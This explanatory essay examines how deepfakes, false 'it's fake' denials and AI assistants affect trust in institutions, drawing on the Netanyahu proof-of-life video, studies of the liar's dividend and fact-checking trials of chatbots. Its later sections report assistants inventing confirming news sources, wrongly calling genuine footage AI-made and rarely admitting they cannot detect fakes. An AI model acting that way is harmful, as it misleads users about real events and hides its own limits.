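# Can AI systems help preserve institutional legitimacy when evidence is contested?

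## What is institutional legitimacy, and how can disputed evidence weaken it?

Institutional legitimacy is the standing that lets a court, government or election office make decisions that bind everyone, including people who dislike those decisions. Citizens seldom see these institutions at work, so they judge them from recordings, official statements and published results, and they need to know which of these to believe. Deepfakes and language models now affect that judgement. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write answers to questions. An AI assistant is a chatbot built on such a model, often with web search, and many people now ask one whether a recording is real or an official claim is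 true.

### A genuine video that many people took for a fake

On 15 March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video to show that he was alive, and many viewers took it as further evidence that he was dead. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and Iranian state media had aired rumours that he had been killed or injured. In the video he collects a coffee at a café on the outskirts of Jerusalem, jokes about the rumours with an aide and shows his hands to the camera. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) describes how the news agency Reuters checked the video. The interior matched older pictures of the café, and the café had published its own photos and videos of the visit that day.

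Netanyahu showed his hands in response to an earlier rumour. Three days before, he had given a press conference by video link, and people shared a still in which he seemed to have six fingers, once a common mistake of AI image generators. A trick of the light had produced the extra finger, as Chopra (2026) explains in *What's real anymore?*, and advanced generators have largely stopped making that mistake. The correction did not spread widely. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, cites monitoring data in which the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March.

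Doubters also challenged the café video, saying that the cup stayed full after a large sip and that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2024 (it showed 2026). According to Chopra, one detection tool rated the clip "96.9 percent AI-generated" while others reached the opposite result. When Tuquero asked specialists, the detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI, and two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) reported that Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, labeled the clip AI-generated in a reply to a user. Netanyahu released more footage, and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2026) described a loop in which each new proof of life met more doubt than the last.

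Viewers in March 2026 had fair grounds for caution about any clip from the war. Lubell and Elwelly note that Netanyahu had toured bombed towns and military bases with little or no press present, and that his own office had supplied the footage. Fakes were also circulating, including an AI-made video of him lying on rubble and a screenshot, apparently forged, in which his office called his status "unconfirmed". The previous autumn, researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats, had found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. The risk "cuts both ways", its researcher Alberto Fittarelli remarked in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). But it was a mistake to conclude that Netanyahu's clip was fake when the café's own pictures were available to check. Researchers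 call disbelief in something true an incorrect rejection.

### What people believe and what an institution deserves

A head of government who cannot convince people that he is alive has a problem, but whether it is a problem of legitimacy depends on which of the word's two senses we use.

In the descriptive sense, an institution is legitimate if people think it has the right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the sociologist Max Weber's classic account, in which people may believe in an order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. Weber thought this belief mattered because it holds a society together more steadily than self-interest or habit does. The psychologist Tom Tyler uses the word similarly. His *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006) describes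 legitimacy as a property that leads people to feel they ought to defer to decisions, and so to follow them voluntarily. A more exact term is perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that an institution has the right to decide and that its decisions should be accepted.

The normative sense concerns whether the institution actually has that right. Philosophers disagree about how to test this. John Rawls asked whether the state can justify its use of force. Joseph Raz proposed a test that bears more directly on evidence, under which an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by judging each case for themselves. For example, a voter who wants the candidate with the most votes to hold office will do better by accepting a competent official count than by guessing from the size of rallies. If the count is careless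 or crooked, that advantage disappears, and the authority is no longer legitimate for that voter.

An institution can pass either test without being right every time. Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, and most people similarly accept that a court keeps its authority after a mistaken verdict.

An institution can be legitimate in one of these two senses but not the other. A government that controls the press, for example, may be seen as legitimate without having earned it. By contrast, the philosopher Tommie Shelby has pointed out that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate because they rightly perceive the social order as unjust. The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's account leaves out people's own standards. In Beetham's view, power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", which requires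 more than people believing that it is legitimate.

Beetham's version helps show how disputed evidence can weaken legitimacy. Nearly everyone in a democracy believes that the side with the most valid votes should win, but whether a particular election met that standard is a question of fact. Two people who share the standard can still reach opposite verdicts if they accept different evidence.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

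A bad decision does not normally turn people against the institution that made it. The usual explanation comes from the political scientist David Easton, whose *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975) separated two attitudes. Specific support is approval of what the current office-holders are doing, and it changes with each decision. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself, and it changes slowly. Someone who thinks the supreme court decided a case wrongly, but that the country should still obey the ruling, has low specific support and high diffuse support.

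Diffuse support can still decline. Writing just after Watergate forced President Richard Nixon from office, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrusting particular presidents to distrusting all presidents. He thought this change in attitude could be traumatic for a political system, even though the difference in wording is small. Disputed evidence could plausibly cause a similar shift. One contested video harms one politician, but a long series of them may persuade people that they can't rely on anything an official body publishes.

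Research in psychology suggests that diffuse support depends in large part on fair procedure. Tyler surveyed defendants in Chicago's traffic court, where judges often dismissed cases without a hearing because the police officer had not come or because a lost day's work seemed punishment enough. According to *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others*, many of these defendants left unhappy even though they had got the best possible result. Tyler's explanation was that the process felt arbitrary because nobody had heard them. By the same argument, people who lose are more willing to accept the loss if they think they had a fair hearing.

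Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, used a nationally representative survey of Americans to test two explanations of why procedure matters. People might treat fair procedure as a sign that the court will find the truth and punish justly, or they might value fair treatment for itself, because it shows that they count. Both explanations had some support, but the strongest influence on the courts' perceived legitimacy was the direct effect of fair procedure, which came mostly from whether people saw judges as trustworthy and concerned about the public. The belief that courts establish the truth added to legitimacy separately, and had a larger effect than the belief that they punish justly.

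These are all perceptions, as Tyler and Sevier note. A court that treated everyone kindly but often convicted the wrong person could score well on such a survey, at least until its errors became known.

Later experiments in Sweden suggest that procedure affects people's acceptance of political decisions less than one would expect from the research on courts. In nine of 28 experiments, political scientists gave high school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. They randomly assigned each class a way to decide, such as a direct vote that the experimenters ran either fairly or unfairly. Most of the other experiments gave students similar choices on paper, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. Students cared about fairness, but their acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they got the outcome they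 wanted than on the procedure. Those who lost also tended to judge the procedure more harshly. Much of the earlier research had looked at decisions about one person, such as a traffic ticket. An election is more like the Swedish cases because it affects everybody at once.

This is why political scientists pay close attention to losers' consent, the willingness of the losing side to accept a result and try again next time. Winners have no reason to contest an election, so their acceptance is little evidence of the system's strength. Losers can refuse, and they take their lead partly from politicians. When results on 29 October 2026 gave Netanyahu's bloc 53 of the 120 seats in Israel's parliament, well short of a majority, his party called the election "stolen", according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). Seven months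 earlier, Netanyahu had himself been the target of a doubt. By calling the election stolen, his party told supporters that they need not accept the result, whether or not the count was sound.

### What surveys of election trust measure

American surveys of election trust typically ask how confident respondents are that their own vote was counted as intended, then ask the same about votes in their county, their state and the nation. Confidence tends to be highest for the respondent's own vote and lowest for the nation. This makes sense because voters have handled their own ballot and perhaps know someone who works at the polling place. For counts elsewhere in the country, they rely on what the news, their party and, increasingly, AI assistants tell them. Disputed evidence can therefore most easily affect answers to the national question, and a reported figure for "trust in elections" is hard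 to interpret without knowing which of the four questions was asked.

The answers also depend heavily on who won. Once the result is known, supporters of the winner report more trust and supporters of the loser report less. After Donald Trump lost the 2020 US presidential election, Republicans' confidence in the national count fell far below Democrats'. When he won in 2024, their confidence rose steeply within weeks, much faster than election offices could have changed how they count votes.

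Several things probably produce this winner effect. People judge a procedure partly by their own outcome, as the Swedish students did. Losing candidates also sometimes allege fraud, which winners hardly ever do. And someone whose friends and neighbours nearly all voted one way will be surprised when the other side wins, and may look for an explanation in the count.

This effect can mislead researchers. Suppose two parties have equally many supporters, and 60 percent of each group trust the national count before the election. Afterwards, 85 percent of winners and 35 percent of losers trust it. The average is still 60 percent, so a survey reporting only the total would show no change, even though trust has fallen sharply among half the electorate. If the other party had won, the two figures would have swapped, even with the same officials counting in the same way. To learn whether something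 else changed trust, such as a fraud allegation or a conversation with an AI assistant, researchers therefore need to compare people who backed the same side, and preferably question them both before and after.

Easton faced a version of this difficulty in the 1970s. He quoted Jack Citrin and David Elkins, who had found that survey measures of political trust "are strongly colored by evaluations of incumbent authorities". A respondent who says "I don't trust the government" may be rejecting the system or only the people currently in office.

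### Recordings, official claims and results

Disputes over evidence reach institutions in three main ways, and each calls for a different kind of check.

In a dispute over a recording, people disagree about whether a video, image or sound clip shows something that happened. The dispute over the café video, for example, concerns a single file, which checkers can compare with other evidence of the same place and time.

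A dispute over an official claim is a disagreement about a statement by a public body, such as the statement by Netanyahu's office in March that he was "fine". IBTimes UK's *Proof Of Life Or Proof Of AI?* describes how little the denial did to stop the rumours. Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the pictures offered for it are authentic. After a deadly strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February, an official Iranian account posted a photograph of a child's bloodied backpack. The news agency AFP judged the photograph very likely AI-generated, as Chopra reports, but the strike and the deaths were real. Anyone who concluded from the photograph that the strike was fake would have incorrectly rejected a true claim.

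No single file or statement settles a dispute over an election result, like the one in Israel in October, because the result combines counts from many polling places under legal rules. The law normally provides ways to challenge a result, such as recounts and court cases. An outsider can examine one video in an afternoon but can't recount a national election, and so has to decide when to rely on the people responsible for counting the votes.

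### Warranted trust

A fall in trust after any of these disputes is sometimes harmful, but it is appropriate if the institution really did fail. Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable an institution is. An election office that counts accurately and corrects its mistakes in public warrants a good deal of trust, but it warrants less if it hides a serious error, regardless of how much trust polls show.

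Disputed evidence can push public trust in an institution below or above what its performance deserves. A forged clip or an unfounded fraud claim can lower trust in a sound institution. Trust in a failing one can stay too high if an official who appears in a genuine recording persuades people to disregard it by calling it a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of such false denials the liar's dividend. A survey of trust alone cannot show whether trust is too low or too high, because it doesn't measure how well the institution did its work. That requires other evidence, such as an audit of the ballots or a court's examination of the disputed material.

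The same standard applies to AI assistants, whether or not they should try to raise trust. Suppose an assistant answers questions about two allegations against an election office, one false and one true. If people trust the office more after both conversations, the assistant has raised trust without making it match the office's conduct any better. Warranted trust would hold steady or recover after the conversation about the false allegation and drop after the one about the true allegation.

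## Does it work to call a real recording fake?

In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by falsely calling a genuine recording fake. Most of the possible harms they surveyed came from people believing fabricated video and audio, but they ended with the danger that people would stop believing in real events.

In their view, the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. A voter who has read a dozen warnings is more likely than one who has never heard of deepfakes to suspect that a clear video of a minister taking a bribe is fake. The accused person doesn't have to make the claim, since supporters can also raise doubts about a recording they would rather not believe, as *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out.

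### Five experiments with American voters

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) was the first experimental test of Chesney and Citron's prediction. It distinguishes two ways a false denial might help a politician.

One route is informational uncertainty, in which the politician reminds people how common fakes are, so that they no longer know what to think. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister said he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012" and asked for patience. The other route is oppositional rallying, in which the politician blames enemies to give supporters a reason to unite. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, did this in 2017 over tapes of derogatory remarks about women and Black people. He called the tapes phony, although experts had confirmed them, and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a Martin Luther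 King Day ceremony.

Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the video and others read a transcript. In the other three, everyone read a transcript. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response or a denial, written by the researchers, that took one of the two routes. They then answered questions about whether they would support, vote for or donate money to the politician, and whether they would defend the politician against critics.

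Both denials worked on people who had only read about the incident. Averaged over four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations is modest, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile, but a single short statement produced it. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read about the incident and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial.

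The same denials mostly failed against video. The researchers tested each denial twice, and support rose in only one of the four comparisons. It rose by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents.

Schiff and colleagues had expected video to be harder to deny, because people tend to treat it as close to seeing something for themselves. But they note that the denials of video may also have failed for another reason. Participants could believe a news story was false by supposing that a reporter had been careless, whereas to believe a video was a deepfake, they had to accept that someone had made the effort to create it. If that is why the denials failed, they should work better now that convincing fakes are so easy to make.

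Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims could become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022, and the one success against video, in the November experiment, might be an early sign of this. However, that experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, which could explain why blaming opponents worked.

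Denials of written reports raised support beyond the politician's loyal supporters. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.28 standard deviations within the politician's own party and by 0.17 within the opposing party. People in the opposing party typically moved from strong disagreement to ordinary disagreement, so the shift would probably win few votes.

It is less clear that the denials changed what people believed. In three experiments they had no significant effect on belief in the story. In a later one, the researchers quoted the offensive remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it. Forty-four percent of participants who saw no denial agreed, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw one. Some people may support a politician again without deciding whether the story is true. Trust in the media was no lower after a denial than when the politician said nothing, but only 23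 to 33 percent of participants trusted the media to begin with.

Two further results make the dividend look weaker. A claim of misinformation did 0.10 standard deviations better than an apology, but not significantly better than a plain denial that didn't mention fakery. Politicians may therefore be gaining from ordinary lying, with deepfakes adding little. When the researchers followed a denial with a fact-check rejecting it, the gain disappeared, although it was already small in that experiment (0.08 standard deviations).

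### A German experiment with a different answer

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that false denials fail against video. They showed German participants genuine footage of one of two American state legislators slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

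On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they falsely called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. This effect is much larger than any Schiff and colleagues found, but the two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Schiff and colleagues, video only | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
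| Participants | About 3,400 American adults | 182 people in Germany, mostly students |
| Video | Insensitive or embarrassing remarks | Slurred speech |
| Alternative to the false denial | Silence | Apology |
| Outcome | Support for the politician | Perceived leadership ability |
| Result | Gain in one of four comparisons | Gain for both politicians |

The response that the false denial is compared with probably matters most. In the German study, a politician who apologises has confirmed being drunk at work, so the gap between the groups could reflect the harm from confessing as much as the benefit of lying. Apologising seems to have done less harm in the American experiments, since a false claim beat an apology by only 0.10 standard deviations. But an apology can partly make up for an offensive remark, while admitting to drunkenness bears directly on competence, which is what the German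 researchers measured.

Participants also rated the video from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated). These ratings were about one point higher after a deepfake claim than after an apology, but this difference in belief accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. Even when one of the politicians apologised, and so accepted that the video was real, the average rating was still 4.09, where 4 meant undecided.

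Familiarity may have played a part too. According to Grohmann and colleagues, half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to their viewers, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. The Germans were seeing unknown politicians for the first time. Slurred speech is also easy to fake. In 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread widely after someone slowed it down so that she sounded drunk.

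The German experiment is good evidence that lying can work better than confessing when there is a video. The American experiments are still the better evidence on whether lying works better than silence. But their participants, in 2021 and 2022, had seen far less AI-made video than anyone who followed the Iran war in 2026, so the finding that video is hard to deny may already be out of date.

### Do warnings about deepfakes backfire?

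Chesney and Citron predicted that educating the public about deepfakes would increase the liar's dividend. This prediction depends on warnings making people doubt genuine recordings. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested whether they do in two online experiments with Americans in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022).

In one experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version of it. In the other, 1,925 people watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect "a woman's right to choose", an unusual position for his party. In both experiments, half saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they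 never said.

The warning made people more suspicious but not more accurate. Of those who watched the deepfake, 35.4 percent thought it was fake with a warning, compared with 24.2 percent without one. But the warning also made participants doubt the genuine clips, and they could not tell the real video of the actor from the fake. It also changed which policies they associated with Romney. Ternovski and colleagues placed the warning directly above the video, so participants may have taken it as a hint about that particular clip. A warning that someone read in a news article last week would presumably have a weaker effect.

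They also describe cases outside the laboratory. In January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although Trump had shared it himself. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". In that case an institution wrongly rejected a recording, and its mistake harmed a member of the public.

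A British experiment with 2,005 people, published in 2020, is often cited alongside this work, but none of its participants watched a genuine video. They watched a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump, and some saw shortened versions without the ending that reveals the trick. The shortened versions did not fool significantly more people, but they left more people unsure whether Obama had ever said it, and those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media. The experiment shows that fakes cause uncertainty, but it can't show whether that uncertainty spreads to real footage.

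Better education might avoid the problem. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. But someone who calls every video fake will also catch every deepfake, so a fuller measure is discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false ones. The tone of a warning also seems to matter. In another American experiment, an alarming account of disinformation increased support for heavily restrictive regulation, while a balanced account that also described the limits of disinformation did not.

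### How commenters in Sudan decided

People who come across a recording on social media usually know who posted it and which side it helps. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how they use this knowledge by classifying the 100 or so most-liked comments on each of two X posts made during Sudan's civil war.

In one post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two associates. Investigators found that the recording was genuine. Of the commenters, 91.4 percent distrusted his denial and 1.9 percent accepted it. The other post, from March 2024, contained a deepfake in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of its commenters, 82.1 percent distrusted the post and 9.4 percent believed it.

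Most commenters reached the right answer both times, but their reasons were not very reassuring. Signs of AI made up only 10.3 percent of the reasons Mohamed identified for distrusting the deepfake, while distrust of the person who posted it made up 37 percent. Some commenters thought the recording was real but defended what the general seemed to say. Ardol's critics paid more attention to the audio. One argued that AI could not yet produce voices that overlapped as these did. That may have been a reasonable argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as the tools improve.

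These comments can't show what Sudanese people in general believed. People who comment on political posts aren't typical, and Mohamed counted a comment as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story told about it. Still, the pattern fits American research from 2020. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that people were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence.

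A third Sudanese case closely resembles the rumours about Netanyahu. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that the rival paramilitary leader known as Hemedti was dead and that AI had generated all the footage of him since. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing that he had died. Of these, 52.6 percent believed the video was real, and the rest either distrusted it or were unsure. The claim came from Hemedti's enemies, and many people wanted it to be true, so this was not a case of someone calling a real recording fake to escape blame.

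### What is lost if recordings stop settling arguments?

Philosophers disagree about how much damage this kind of doubt can do. Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings matter most for their effect on testimony, meaning what people tell one another. When two witnesses disagree, a recording can show which is right. And because anyone might be recorded, people have a reason to be careful and honest even when no camera is running. Rini calls this an "epistemic backstop". If deepfakes remove it, testimony about unrecorded events also becomes less trustworthy. A minister who knows that any video can be dismissed as fake, for example, has less reason to tell the truth about a meeting that nobody filmed.

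Don Fallis argues that fakes reduce the information videos carry. On his account, a video carries information about an event if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Suppose a minister who takes a bribe has a 50 percent chance of appearing in a video of it, and an innocent minister has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a fake one. Such a video is then 500 times as likely to exist if the minister is guilty. If easily made fakes raise the innocent minister's chance to 5 percent, the ratio falls to 10. A viewer who initially thought innocence ten times as likely as guilt should be about 98 percent sure of guilt after seeing the video in the first case, but only 50 percent sure in the second.

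This viewer may never have seen a deepfake but has made no mistake, because the genuine video proves less than it used to. That also makes a false denial somewhat useful in court. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), it can help a defendant even if the judges finally reject it.

Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks that arguments like these overstate the camera's role in making recordings trustworthy. People have doctored photographs for almost as long as they have taken them, so a recording was never a guarantee of truth. In his view, people could trust recordings because of social practices, such as newsroom rules against altering pictures and the disgrace of photographers who break them. Communities have repaired these practices after earlier kinds of fakery and can do so again. He therefore regards deepfakes as a social problem and rejects predictions of an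 "epistemic apocalypse" caused by technology.

His reply fits Fallis's arithmetic better than it might seem to, because the chance that a video is fake depends on its source. A clip from a source that checks its material can keep a high likelihood ratio even when the internet is full of forgeries. His reply also helps to explain what happened in Gabon. President Ali Bongo fell ill in October 2018, and his government told the public little about his condition. When it released a video of him at the new year, critics called the video a deepfake, and Schiff and colleagues note that this allegation helped to spur an attempted coup. The existence of deepfakes made the allegation possible, but people already had a reason to take it seriously because the government had been secretive for months.

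Rini's argument is harder to answer where no trusted source exists. Newsroom rules are little help to people who believe newsrooms are lying, and Mohamed reports that many Sudanese regard fact-checkers as biased too. Recordings used to have some force even for people who trusted nobody on the other side. An AI assistant weakens that force further when it wrongly calls real footage fake, as Grok did with Netanyahu's café video.

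## How well do AI assistants judge disputed recordings and claims?

Grok labelled Netanyahu's café video AI-generated, although the café had published its own pictures of the visit. An assistant that found those pictures could have answered correctly without judging whether the video looked fake. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, assistants did badly when they judged a recording by its appearance and much better when they found reliable reports about it. But few such reports exist in the first hours after an event, when a false video can spread fastest.

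### How an assistant can check a clip

When someone uploads a clip and asks whether it is real, an AI assistant can examine the content, read a provenance record, test for a watermark, or search for earlier copies and reports. It may run several of these checks, one, or none before answering.

Looking at the content means searching the picture for things a camera would not have recorded, such as garbled lettering on a sign or a hand that merges with a cup. A clear mistake is good evidence that AI made the clip. Finding no mistakes is much weaker evidence that the clip is real, because the best generators now make few. Real footage can also seem to contain mistakes, as when a trick of the light made Netanyahu appear to have six fingers.

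Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested how well people can tell real video from fake by appearance alone. They used silent five-second clips of one person speaking, some real and some made by seven recent video generators. People recognised 76.0 percent of the real clips but only 52.6 percent of the fakes. That is better than guessing, since they called fake clips fake about twice as often as they called real clips fake.

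Specialist software did not do well either. Given one real clip and one fake, the best of nine detectors would rate the fake as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, and the worst 44 percent. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The same detectors scored between 76 and 94 percent on an older type of fake that alters only the face. All nine were trained on a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019, so detectors trained on newer material may do better.

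A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing the file's origin and edit history. OpenAI's video generator Sora attaches one that follows the C2PA industry standard. An intact record is strong evidence of a file's origin, but it can't show whether the caption is accurate. The record is also easy to lose. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter found that Sora's download button kept a video's record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. The reporter also asked ChatGPT about a video that still had its record, and ChatGPT confidently answered that there was none.

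A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that an AI tool puts in its output so that people or software can recognise it later. Sora's visible watermark is a small logo that moves around the frame, and free websites will remove it. Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, is part of the image or sound itself and is designed to survive changes such as cropping. When a user asks Gemini, Google's assistant, whether a file has a SynthID watermark, Gemini passes the file to a separate detector and relays the result. Finding a SynthID watermark is very strong evidence that an AI tool generated or edited the file, but the file could still be a genuine photograph that someone retouched with AI.

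A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a recording is genuine. A fake may come from a tool that adds no watermark, someone may have removed the mark, or the detector may be unable to read it. In July 2026 Gemini could recognise only the output of Google's own tools, although other companies had begun to use Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI ran a separate website for checking its own output. Suppose that 30 of every 100 fakes have a mark that a given detector can read. The detector will find no watermark in the other 70 fakes or in almost any genuine clip, so "no watermark found" is the usual result for both.

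An assistant can also relay a detector's result incorrectly. In *Warning*, Schenk describes a fault that the fact-checking site Lead Stories found when Gemini gave contradictory answers about one video. Schenk uploaded a real file and an AI-made file to each of four conversations, varying the order. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and the site confirmed this with its own tests. Until then, anyone who checked several files in one conversation could have accepted a fake or rejected a genuine picture because Gemini appeared to be reporting the result of a watermark test.

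Searching for earlier copies and reports is the method closest to what human fact-checkers do. If a video was already online in 2020, it can't show a fire in 2026. Buildings and street signs can establish where someone filmed it. But finding no other copies is weak evidence against a new clip, since a witness may have been the only person filming. Search results can also be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared the sources that four assistants cited when asked about 100 claims on subjects prone to misinformation. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, cited the most credible sources, while OpenAI's GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive subjects.

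### Fakes without a watermark

In *AI Fools Itself* (2026), Chomnalez and Marchl of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether AI assistants can identify a fake video after its watermark is removed. They used Sora to make 20 videos of false claims that had spread online, and removed the watermark logo from a copy of each with a free tool. They uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per assistant for each version. An answer counted as a failure if the assistant accepted the video as real or declined to judge.

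| | Failures without watermark | Failures with watermark | Answers admitting it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

In some wrong answers, the assistants cited evidence that could not have existed. When shown a video of an invented event in which an immigration officer arrested a six-year-old child, ChatGPT and Gemini both placed the event at the border between the United States and Mexico and said that news sources confirmed it or were consistent with it. A visible Sora logo did not always prevent mistakes. Grok described a video about fighter jets that still had the logo as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist.

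OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. The last column of the table is therefore the most worrying, because it shows that ChatGPT almost never told users this. An assistant could at least disclose this limit, since doing so doesn't require the ability to detect fakes.

The test was small, and The Decoder estimates that it used GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were current in January 2026. It included no genuine videos, so the failure rates don't cover how often the assistants mistake real videos for fake ones.

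### Five months of questions about claims in the news

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking assistants about the claims its reporters were checking. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. The reporter put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing the fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six after.

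In 14 of the 33 earlier errors, a model accepted an AI-made or edited picture or video as real. All five models in the trial confirmed at least one of two fake images of Earth from space, for example, and three accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window. In another ten errors, a model linked genuine material to the wrong place, time or event, which a better fake detector would not have prevented. ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed a fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street name, a date and the Israeli broadcaster that had supposedly posted it first.

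Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Grok made or shared 23 of the 33 earlier errors, ChatGPT nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest Google model in the trial.

Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself once Full Fact's article was online. Grok cited Full Fact when correcting itself about a fake picture of burning ambulances, as did one Gemini model when withdrawing a false story about a confrontation in the House of Commons. But two Gemini models kept confirming one of the fake pictures of Earth. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

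OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had reached the models through the channel that software developers use, which they said was not how most people use their assistants. OpenAI added that the questions should have included the image or video itself instead of a link to a social media post. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to test image analysis, since an assistant may not be able to open the post. But people often ask about a post rather than upload a file, especially on X.

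Google also called the Gemini models out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to Google's most recent generation at the time. Full Fact's articles were also online for Gemini to find by the time of the retest, so the retest can't show how assistants answer before anyone has published a correction, which was the trial's main focus.

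### Genuine recordings that assistants called fake

In March 2026, a user on X asked Grok whether a photograph of the Glasgow fire was real, and Grok repeatedly answered that AI had made it. Grok also supported a false caption on a real video of the fire, placing it in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how the charity traced the photograph to a street near Glasgow Central Station and matched its details to other images of the fire. The charity also matched the video to footage that the BBC had used.

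Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake in Full Fact's trial. People had shared genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates with a false caption, and Gemini called the footage AI-generated both before and after Full Fact published its article. Someone who accepted this answer would be right to reject the caption, but would wrongly conclude that the fire never happened. If the footage had shown an official's misconduct, the same error would have helped the official dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

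Automated fact-checkers have made the same mistake about political events. On X, users can correct posts by writing Community Notes, which other users rate, and since September 2025 AI programs have been able to write them too. Columbia Journalism Review describes one such program that wrongly disputed genuine footage of the "No Kings" protests and later posted a correction saying that the video did come from 2025.

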